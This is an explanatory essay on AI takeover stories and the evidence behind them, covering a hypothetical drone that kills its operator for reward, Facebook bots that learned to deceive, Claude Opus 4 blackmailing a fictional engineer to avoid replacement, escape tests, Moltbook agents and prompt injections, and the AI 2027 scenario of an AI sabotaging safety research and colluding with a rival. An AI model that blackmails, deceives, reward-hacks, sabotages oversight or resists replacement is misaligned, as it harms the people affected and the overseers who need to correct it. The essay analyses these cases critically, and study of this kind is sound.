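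The imagined failure is still a fair illustration of a badly specified reward. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each missile site, finds ten sites, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. It scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator and destroys all ten sites. If the trainers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, that strategy scores only 50 and obedience is best again. But they haven't deducted anything for destroying the tower, so a drone that destroys the tower and then all ten sites scores 100. Like Russell's coffee robot, the drone could do this without fearing or hating anyone, because somebody's decisions reduce its score.

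A better reward would give points only for strikes that the operator had approved. The drone would then gain nothing by killing the operator or cutting the link, because nobody could approve its strikes. But the drone could still raise its score by sending the operator misleading pictures that made a harmless building look like a missile site.

Hamilton's example doesn't explain how the operator controls the drone's weapons. The drone waits for permission to attack a missile site but apparently needs none to attack its operator. The operator's refusal must therefore have been an instruction that the drone could ignore, not a lock on its weapons. If the weapons could fire only on a signal from the operator, a drone that destroyed the communications tower would disarm itself. The drone would also learn the attack from rewards only if the simulation allowed it to hit its operator and it happened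 to try. How plausible the outcome is depends on these design choices.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

The story about Facebook began with a real experiment. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots to negotiate how to split a small pile of books, hats and balls. The whole pile was worth 10 points to each bot, but the bots valued the items differently and neither could see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

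The researchers first trained a bot to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning, in which bots negotiated with each other and the reward was the number of points in the final deal.

This reward depended on who got which items, not on how the bots worded their messages, so it gave them no incentive to keep to English. When the researchers let both bots learn at once, a message only had to work on the other bot, which was changing too. If an odd repetition happened to lead to a good deal, training made both the repetition and the response that had made it work more likely. Fortune (2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else" and interprets it as a bot asking for three items and offering the rest. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) expresses doubt that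 a similar exchange was a language at all. Lewis and colleagues did not analyse the odd messages, so the bots may have been using a simple code or producing mostly noise.

The paper covers the matter in one sentence, reporting that updating both bots "led to divergence from human language". The researchers stopped updating the bot that imitated people, so the other had to write messages that worked on a partner trained only on human English. They also trained the second bot on the human conversations again after every four rounds of reinforcement learning, to bring its wording back towards them.

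The paper came out in June 2017, but the alarm began at the end of July. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected headlines such as "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The Independent reported that Facebook had shut down two AIs that used "a strange language only they understood", and Kirkpatrick shared the article on a robotics website in *Facebook’s artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017). The Sun, a British newspaper, asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

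These headlines left out the cause. Nothing in the reward had favoured English, and the researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. They then carried on with the research. Sneha (2017) explains in *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI* that some outlets reported that Facebook had shut the program down when its researchers had only reprogrammed it. "Shut down" has a small basis in fact, since the researchers did stop training both bots together. Researchers routinely abandon methods that don't give them what they want, but "shut down" suggests a frightened owner switching off a dangerous machine.

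Invented languages were not new in this research either. Lewis and colleagues cite two other 2017 papers in which researchers used reinforcement learning to get AI agents to invent languages.

Lewis and colleagues also reported in their introduction that their bots had learned to deceive, a more worrying result that the headlines missed. A bot would pretend to want items that were worthless to it, so that it could later appear to compromise by giving them up. No one had programmed this tactic, but the reward favoured it. In one negotiation with a person, only the hats had any value to the bot. It first asked for everything except the ball, then "settled" for the hats. The bot got the maximum 10 points and the person got 6.

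The toughest bots also planned ahead by simulating how a conversation might continue. They reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations with the imitating bot but in only 57% of those with people. They tended to repeat the same demand, which worked on the bot they had practised with, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. With failed negotiations counted as zero, the toughest bots averaged 4.6 points against people, slightly less than the imitating bot's 4.7. People averaged 4.2 points against the toughest bots, compared with 5.8 against the imitating bot.

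Safety researchers have reason to care when AI systems communicate in ways people can't read, because this makes the systems harder to supervise. But the deceptive bots wrote readable English, so keeping the messages in English would not have prevented the deception.

### Claude and the fictional engineer

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model in May 2025, described tests in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

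Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, and more often when they implied that its values were different. Earlier Claude models also used blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic reported the limits of this result alongside it. The testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. It nearly always acted openly, and Anthropic found no sign of a consistent hidden goal.

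The system card also describes such extreme acts as rare and difficult to elicit in the final model. This doesn't contradict the 84%, which is the rate of blackmail in a scenario that testers built to provoke it, not in ordinary tasks. Estimating the danger in practice also requires knowing how often similar situations arise. In a hypothetical case where an agent did ten million jobs and one in a million resembled the test, there would be ten such situations and, at the same rate, about eight blackmail attempts. A model could therefore be harmless in nearly all its work and still be unsafe to use at a large scale.

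Headlines about the test omitted different details. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the emails were fictional, but only in the body of the article. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* leaves out the set-up and describes the engineer as if he existed, so a reader could take it as a report of a crime.

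PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84% in its headline without the scenario that produced it. The headline also quoted an assessment by an outside organisation, Apollo Research, that Claude "engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model" it had studied. Apollo had tested an early version of the model and advised Anthropic against releasing it. According to the system card, that version was far too ready to follow harmful instructions, and in most of the tests Apollo told it to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic later reduced the problem. It had no results from the same tests on the released model, but believed, based on similar tests, that the released model behaved roughly like other models. The headline therefore presented findings about two different versions of Claude as a single finding.

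The system card also described what The Decoder called "escape attempts". In some of these tests, Claude was told that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's computers and should carry on, which it usually did. Anthropic attributed this mainly to excessive deference, because the model trusted instructions that seemed to come from an earlier copy of itself. Excessive obedience can be dangerous, but it is almost the opposite of revolt. Claude rarely began an escape on its own, and when it did, it was usually in scenarios where its makers were about to retrain it for something plainly harmful.

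In June 2025, Anthropic published a fuller study, *Agentic Misalignment*. Willison reports in a blog post of the same name that the study covered 16 models and that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's later summary of its work on the problem. The difference from 84% shows how much the rate can depend on the version of the test. In *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, Thubron (2026) correctly called the victim fictional, but wrote that Claude had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence, which makes the highest result from one test sound like a general response to threats.

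### The dispute over the blackmail test

Critics of the test object that its designers steered the model towards blackmail. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and noted that the model had survival-like objectives and no ethical way to pursue them. The emails mention only one useful secret, and it concerns the person the model would need to blackmail. A model trained on human writing might recognise this as the beginning of a thriller and continue the plot. On this view, the test shows only that Claude can write a blackmail scene.

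The criticism is clearly right that the test can't show how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, though Anthropic never claimed that it could. But while the designers removed the model's other ways of avoiding replacement, they did not force it to blackmail the engineer. It could still accept replacement, which is what its developers would want. It blackmailed the engineer 84% of the time, so it accepted replacement at most 16% of the time.

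Anthropic researchers later found some support for the idea that the model was continuing a story. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model treated the test as the start of a drama and fell back on what its early training had taught it about how AIs behave, possibly from science fiction. In a related test, in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Such behaviour could still do harm outside a test, because companies often give AI assistants names of their own, and an agent playing a villain can send harmful emails if it has access to a real account.

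Kutasov and colleagues call the test representative of "a much broader failure" in the model's alignment. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That was enough for a chatbot, but it did not reliably carry over to an agent with tools. When the researchers added tool descriptions to the safety exercises, misconduct fell substantially, even though the exercises didn't require the tools.

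They also gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples similar to the tests, in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar examples, in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
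| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The conversations in the last row worked with about a tenth as much text as the 10,000 examples, even though they were much less like the tests. The model trained on them also did best in a wider assessment of its behaviour. Advice about other people's dilemmas would probably not have removed the blackmail if it had been only a quirk of one contrived plot, so the result supports the researchers' view that the test exposed a general gap in the training.

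Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning it never resorted to blackmail. This is progress, but the score alone doesn't show how much, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, yet in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training a model on a safety test can improve its score without fixing the underlying fault.

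The perfect scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are better evidence, because Anthropic did not train those models on near-copies of the test. However, their training data may have included descriptions of the scenario, which was famous by 2026, and a model that recognises it may behave well for that reason. Most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem because they used models whose initial training had ended before *Agentic Misalignment* came out.

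*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) has since reported on new simulations with models from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled records or coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers call these cases early warning signs, not real incidents. They also warn against ranking models by their failure rates. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they had not found a set-up that makes the model fail. The same caution applies to comparisons based on the 84% figure.

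Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing graphs, rejected a change proposed by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Unlike the blackmail in the test, this attack had a real target, though it was milder and nowhere near a takeover.

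## Takeover stories written by chatbots

In the blackmail tests, researchers wrote a story and observed how a model responded to it. Chatbots can also write whole takeover stories, which some readers have taken for confessions or inside reports. Much of the material in these stories comes from people, because the models' training text includes decades of fiction about machines that take over.

### Why a chatbot confesses to secret plans

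In the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict how a text continues. To continue a story well, it has to keep track of what the characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference. An early version of an Anthropic model, trained only through this first stage, wrote that David wanted the job himself and gave her a lukewarm reference.

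Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, argue that the helpful assistant a user talks to is also a character of this kind. Later training makes it the usual character but leaves the model able to play others. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. Many characters could fit the start of a conversation, and each new line rules some out.

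In one demonstration, part of a sentence was enough to make a chatbot write like a fictional AI villain. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, but wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and then reasoned about how to keep this hidden. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. But the model had to name a secret goal to complete the sentence, and Bostrom's paperclip-making superintelligence is a common example in writing about AI takeover.

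A confession like this is weak evidence of a plan because a model without a plan would probably write it too. Suppose a model with a sinister plan would complete the sentence in a sinister way 95% of the time, and a model without one 90% of the time. Reading the confession should then multiply the odds that the plan exists by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Logs of an agent taking steps towards a plan during ordinary work, when no one had prompted it to act out a takeover, would be much better evidence.

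Role-play explains where a chatbot's takeover stories come from, but an agent with real tools can still do harm while playing a role. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Real customers would have paid the inflated prices even if the model was only playing a dishonest trader.

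Training can also change which character a model usually plays. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, some began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues think the training made a malicious character more likely, because the people who write such code unasked are careless or hostile. This effect disappeared when the researchers explicitly requested insecure code during training. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter version of the post, compares the difference to that between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

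Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the characters account for everything an AI system does. The underlying model might have aims of its own and play the friendly assistant only to achieve them, or it might have no aims and just simulate whoever is speaking. If it does have aims, a friendly conversation would be weak evidence that the system is safe, just as a sinister one is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

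### Geoff Lewis's "non-governmental system"

On 15 July 2025, Geoff Lewis, managing partner of the investment firm Bedrock and an early OpenAI backer, posted a video on X about a hidden "non-governmental system". He said that a single person had started it and that he was its original target. In passages quoted by the technology news site Futurism, he claimed that the system had harmed more than 7,000 people, partly by disrupting their funds and relationships, and had "extinguished 12 lives".

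Lewis also posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies. He wrote that he had mapped the system over years and that GPT had "independently recognized and sealed the pattern". The replies looked like classified files. One referred to a "sealed internal containment event" and gave it an archive code, RZ-43.112-KAPPA.

Observers quickly pointed out that the screenshots resembled stories from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-writing website, Futurism reported. The stories are written as official reports by a secret organisation that captures monsters and other strange objects. A typical entry numbers the object, sets out procedures for containing it and blacks out some of the names. The site has thousands of these entries, so a model trained on web text could easily have learned the form.

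A chatbot may well reply with a file when a user asks about hidden systems in this vocabulary. Jordan Burgess, a software engineer and founder of an AI company, told Lewis that ChatGPT "will write semi-coherent gibberish if you ask it to". It may not need to be asked. Tangermann's *It Doesn’t Take Much Conversation for ChatGPT to Suck Users Into Bizarre* reports that the chatbot will follow users into conspiracy stories with little prompting.

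Lewis presented ChatGPT's answers as independent evidence, but after months of conversation with him, they weren't independent of what he had told it. A tester could ask the model neutral questions from a new account, without using any of Lewis's terms, and see whether the system came up. Even if it did, the model could not confirm that OpenAI had archived a containment event, because a chatbot has no general access to its maker's internal files.

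The posts differ from the leaks about Q* and the Japanese laboratory because Lewis gave his name and had a real connection to OpenAI. His investment in the company may have made the files look like inside information, but they were ChatGPT output, not company records. The claim about the 12 deaths would be the easiest to check. With names and dates, an investigator could look for death certificates and police reports without relying on Lewis or ChatGPT.

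### The agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. People could supposedly only watch. It seemed to offer better evidence than one person's screenshots, because anyone could see the chatbots' posts as they appeared. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software by the engineer Peter Steinberger that connects a language model to tools.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours. The agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and appeared to be inventing a private language. Newstex's *The agents are real but the hype is not* quotes one post whose author claimed to know 50,000 ways to end civilisation and to be "just waiting for permission to end everything".

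Famous people spread the story. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the point at which machine intelligence rapidly advances beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, in a post quoted by the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Others suggested the agents were plotting against their owners.

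Karpathy shared screenshots of a post whose author wanted private spaces where agents could talk without people reading their messages. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review later found the post was written by a person pretending to be a bot. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that itself warns of catastrophe from AI, checked other viral screenshots. He found that several either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

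People could pose as agents on Moltbook because the site barely checked who was posting. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone and that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that the open database let people post as any agent.

MIT Technology Review called even the posts written by bots "more puppetry than autonomy", in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026). Cobus Greyling, an expert it interviewed, said that nothing happened without "explicit human direction". That is true of how the agents were set up, since a person had to create each one and could give it a personality, but not of every post. An OpenClaw agent could run on a schedule, read the forum and post something its owner had never seen.

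#### What the timing of posts can reveal

Li tried to tell these scheduled posts from posts prompted by people. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site at intervals of at least four hours, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

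The data covered 226,938 posts over two weeks. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li then looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral themes.

| Theme | Li's judgement of its origin | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Human | The first agent posted irregularly |
| Crustafarianism | Human | The first agent posted irregularly |
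| Cryptocurrency promotion | Human | The first agent posted irregularly |
| Hostility to humanity | Human | Such posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total after the site went offline and its owners had to reconnect their agents |
| Talk of "my human" | The platform | Moltbook's own instructions used the phrase |
| Secret languages | Unclear | Such posts fell only from 0.75% to 0.48% |

None of the six themes began with an agent that clearly looked autonomous. Even before the site went offline, fewer than one in 200 posts were about hostility to humanity, which is less than the headlines suggested.

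The method has serious weaknesses. Li had no posts of known origin and so could not measure how often the labels were wrong. An agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night would post irregularly without any prompting, and a person could schedule prompts at regular hours. The study also had to leave out 82% of the agents because they had posted fewer than five times.

The shutdown was meant to provide an independent check, but Li's account of it is inconsistent. Li writes in one place that the agents that looked human-influenced returned first, and in another that the regular ones did. Li also gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, but the dates in the paper put it at about 68. All the agents needed their owners to reconnect them, so the order of return may mostly reflect which owners were paying attention. Hostile posts could also have declined simply because jokes and fashions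 on a new website often fade within days.

Li's results therefore don't establish what share of Moltbook was human. They agree with MIT Technology Review's findings that people were involved in much of the most alarming material, but they don't explain the secret languages. Some other researchers did not try to separate people from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) accepts the site's premise that there were "no human users in the interaction loop". *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that checks on who ran the accounts were weak or absent, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not verify that the accounts were non-human.

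Whoever wrote the posts, there was little sign of the sustained discussion that a plot would need. Of the comments Li collected, 93.8% replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in about 1% of cases, compared with 20–30% in human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the whole site was a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online. Agents can coordinate, however, as some did in the break-ins of 2026.

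#### Real causes and real effects

In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander proposes a practical way to separate real posts from role-play. He sets aside whether the agents are conscious and asks whether a post has real causes and effects. If an agent complains that its owner makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, somebody can check whether it does. If an agent threatens to end civilisation, the equivalent question is whether it has taken any step towards doing so or has any means to.

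Moltbook's security problems gave agents' owners more reason to worry than a takeover manifesto did. Researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory, whom Li cites, found attempted prompt injections in 2.6% of the content. These are instructions hidden in a text to make any AI system that reads it do something its owner didn't ask for. A post that didn't mention a takeover could still trick an agent with access to its owner's files into sending them to a stranger. The open database had also exposed about 1.5 million access keys, which would let an outsider take over agents' accounts.

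### Does takeover fiction make AI behave worse?

Stories about hostile AI might help make AI hostile if models imitate the villains in their training text. Alex Turner, who had earlier led the work on the power-seeking theorem, made this argument in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He suggested that training a model to predict a blog post about how powerful AI will have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals.

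Language models can learn to behave in ways that their training text only describes. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so.

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that the original source of the blackmail in its tests was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

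The evidence for this was indirect. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the later stage of training had accidentally rewarded misconduct, or whether the misconduct came from the first stage and later training had failed to remove it. When they put a smaller model through a reduced version of the later training, its rate of misconduct fell only slightly before levelling off. This supports the second explanation, but it doesn't identify which texts were responsible, because histories and crime novels also contain blackmail. To show that writing about evil AI was the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models with different amounts of it.

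#### An experiment with four models

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied what the text said about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI and negative passages about intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more models got ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

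The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to its developers or to itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the models had learned anything more general.

| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
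|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the models choose badly less often, which supports Turner. Adding documents about bad AI had a much smaller effect, and none on the questions without matching documents. A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so both 45% and 51% are close to guessing. Adding documents about good AI made by far the largest difference, and the effect carried over to the questions without matching documents.

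But after the researchers trained all four models to act as chatbots, the one that had seen extra documents about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. Some models that received such documents only towards the end of the first stage did stay worse. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI produce a more malign assistant, which is true of some of these late versions but not of the main one.

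The good examples had a lasting benefit. When the finished chatbots were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

These models were small and far behind the best available, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. The models only had to choose between two written answers, which is very different from working for hours with real tools. It's also unclear from the study whether fiction in particular is to blame, because the artificial documents included news articles, research papers and lecture transcripts as well as science fiction, and the filter removed safety research along with the films.

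Tice and colleagues tested some fiction separately, but only stories with a kind AI. They rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include one, such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories were much less effective than documents that directly described an AI making a difficult choice, perhaps because so much of a novel is plot and scenery. Kutasov and colleagues had more success combining stories about admirable AIs with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. The combination cut the blackmail rate in their test from 65% to 19%, but the result doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

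#### Whether people should stop writing such stories

Futurism objected that Anthropic was blaming the internet for its own model's behaviour. Anthropic may be right about where the behaviour came from, but it would still be responsible for it because it chose the training text and released the model. Turner called the effect still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

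A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* expected people to use Turner's idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warns about AI, but the idea would be a poor reason to stop warning. Commenters also doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens, and the amount of text used in the experiment supports them. The documents about bad AI in the main training stage came to about 5 billion tokens, roughly the length of 37,000 novels. They raised the rate of bad choices by at most six percentage points, so a novelist who dropped a plot about a murderous computer would have no measurable effect.

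Developers have far more influence because they can remove training text or add to it, and the results favour adding. Many of the documents that helped most described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so training a model on text about the danger can apparently help if the model is also trained on text about a better choice. The Moltbook manifestos are now web text too, and the companies that collect such text for their next models can decide what to do with them.

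## AI 2027, a forecast written as a story

Some people who make the technical argument about AI risk also write takeover fiction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a mostly month-by-month story about a fictional company that loses control of its AI, with charts and forecasts alongside. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' drafts in a livelier style.

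Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. One reader was the American vice president, JD Vance, who told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, a worry the characters in the story share.

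### The plot and its two endings

The company, OpenBrain, trains AI systems to do AI research, so that each system can help build the next. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes software better than any person. The copies make OpenBrain's progress in AI methods only four times faster, partly because they are still poor at choosing which experiments to run. Agent-3 can also reason by passing long lists of numbers back to itself, which people can't read, instead of writing its thoughts down in words.

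An ordinary fault in training leads its successor, Agent-4, to treat honesty as an annoying constraint. OpenBrain mostly rewards it for succeeding at tasks, and except in a few subjects where answers can be checked, the company can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. OpenBrain already trusts Agent-4 with research and computer security, so instead of trying to escape, it plans to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some safety research, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times.

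A committee of executives and officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to continue, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. The American and Chinese systems secretly agree to design a successor that serves them both, and in 2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

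In the "slowdown" ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. They replace it with a weaker system that reasons in readable English, which they use to build safer successors. People stay in charge of AI, but *AI 2027* describes those in charge as a "tiny circle", so this ending raises the same problem as an AI-enabled coup.

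Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either course, though they think slowing down is the better choice. By July 2026 Larsen was arguing for a much slower pace, under an international deal that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

*AI 2027* gives a far better explanation than *The Terminator* of how an AI gains power. Someone has a reason to approve each early extension of Agent-5's authority, and does so. The later steps rely heavily on superhuman persuasion, which is harder to assess. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that forecasting at this point is like trying to predict the moves of a much better chess player.

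### The forecasts behind the dates

The writers drafted the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. For the period through 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. They trusted their forecast far less after that, because in the story AI greatly speeds up AI research. Between March and December 2027, the story's AI goes from matching the best programmers to surpassing people at every mental task. The writers thought this stage could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower.

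The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for such systems to arrive, but didn't think arrival by then was more likely than not. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, give every other year less, and still think the event will probably come later. Lifland's median date for an AI that could do all the work of the best programmers was 2030, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the team added a note to *AI 2027* to prevent misunderstandings about this.

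### Why the authors chose a story

Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often too vague to check. Writing a detailed scenario forces people to decide what happens next, and can help them notice connections they would otherwise miss. The group compares this to the US military's simulations of a war over Taiwan.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the project as the sequel to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He got many things wrong in that scenario, but he correctly predicted models that reason step by step, sweeping American limits on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million.

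Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use fiction differently in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its middle part follows a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it. Sable spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer, which leaves people dependent on AI for treatment while Sable gains power. They present the story as one illustration of how humanity might lose, and predict only its ending. They argue that someone playing chess against a far stronger program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it.

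The comparison works only if the AI is far stronger and is an opponent. The Sable story can't establish either, though Yudkowsky and Soares argue for both elsewhere in the book. The story also has no timetable to check against events, so a critic has to attack the argument. A critic of *AI 2027* can also wait and see whether its predictions come true.

### How detail changes a story's probability

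Adding detail to a story can make it feel more likely while making it less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

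Both groups thought it improbable, but the second group's average estimate was about three times as high. That estimate should have been lower, because relations might also break down without an invasion. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, which probably made it easier to imagine.

Longer stories leave more room for this mistake. Suppose a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole plot then has about an 11% chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰). A reader who finds every step likely could easily conclude that the whole story is likely too. The probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises multiply in the same way, but each premise covers a wide range of events, while *AI 2027* includes details as narrow as a 6–4 vote.

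In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agreed that vague claims are more likely to be true, and said the team had aimed for the most plausible story at that level of detail. He thinks specific hypotheses are worth working through even when a particular one is unlikely.

The team also presents the scenario as one path among many. A low probability for one plot doesn't imply a low probability for its ending. If a thousand separate plots ended in takeover and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total chance of a takeover would be 10%. But there are also countless possible peaceful futures, so the ease of inventing takeover plots isn't evidence that takeover is likely.

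The AI Futures Project has since published other scenarios. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals, each only a month behind, because the real race had turned out closer than the one in *AI 2027*.

The story's detail also lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that individuals should have loyal AI on their own computers. In a comment on *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. They could then argue about whether that part is realistic.

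### The dispute over the timeline model

The charts and computer code made the story look more solid than ordinary fiction. A computational physicist who writes as titotal thought this combination might explain why it spread so widely. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the code that produced the dates and concluded that the model's basic structure was highly questionable.

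The model starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The forecasters used an 80% success rate and a starting horizon of 15 minutes. They then calculated when the horizon would be long enough for an AI to replace the best programmers.

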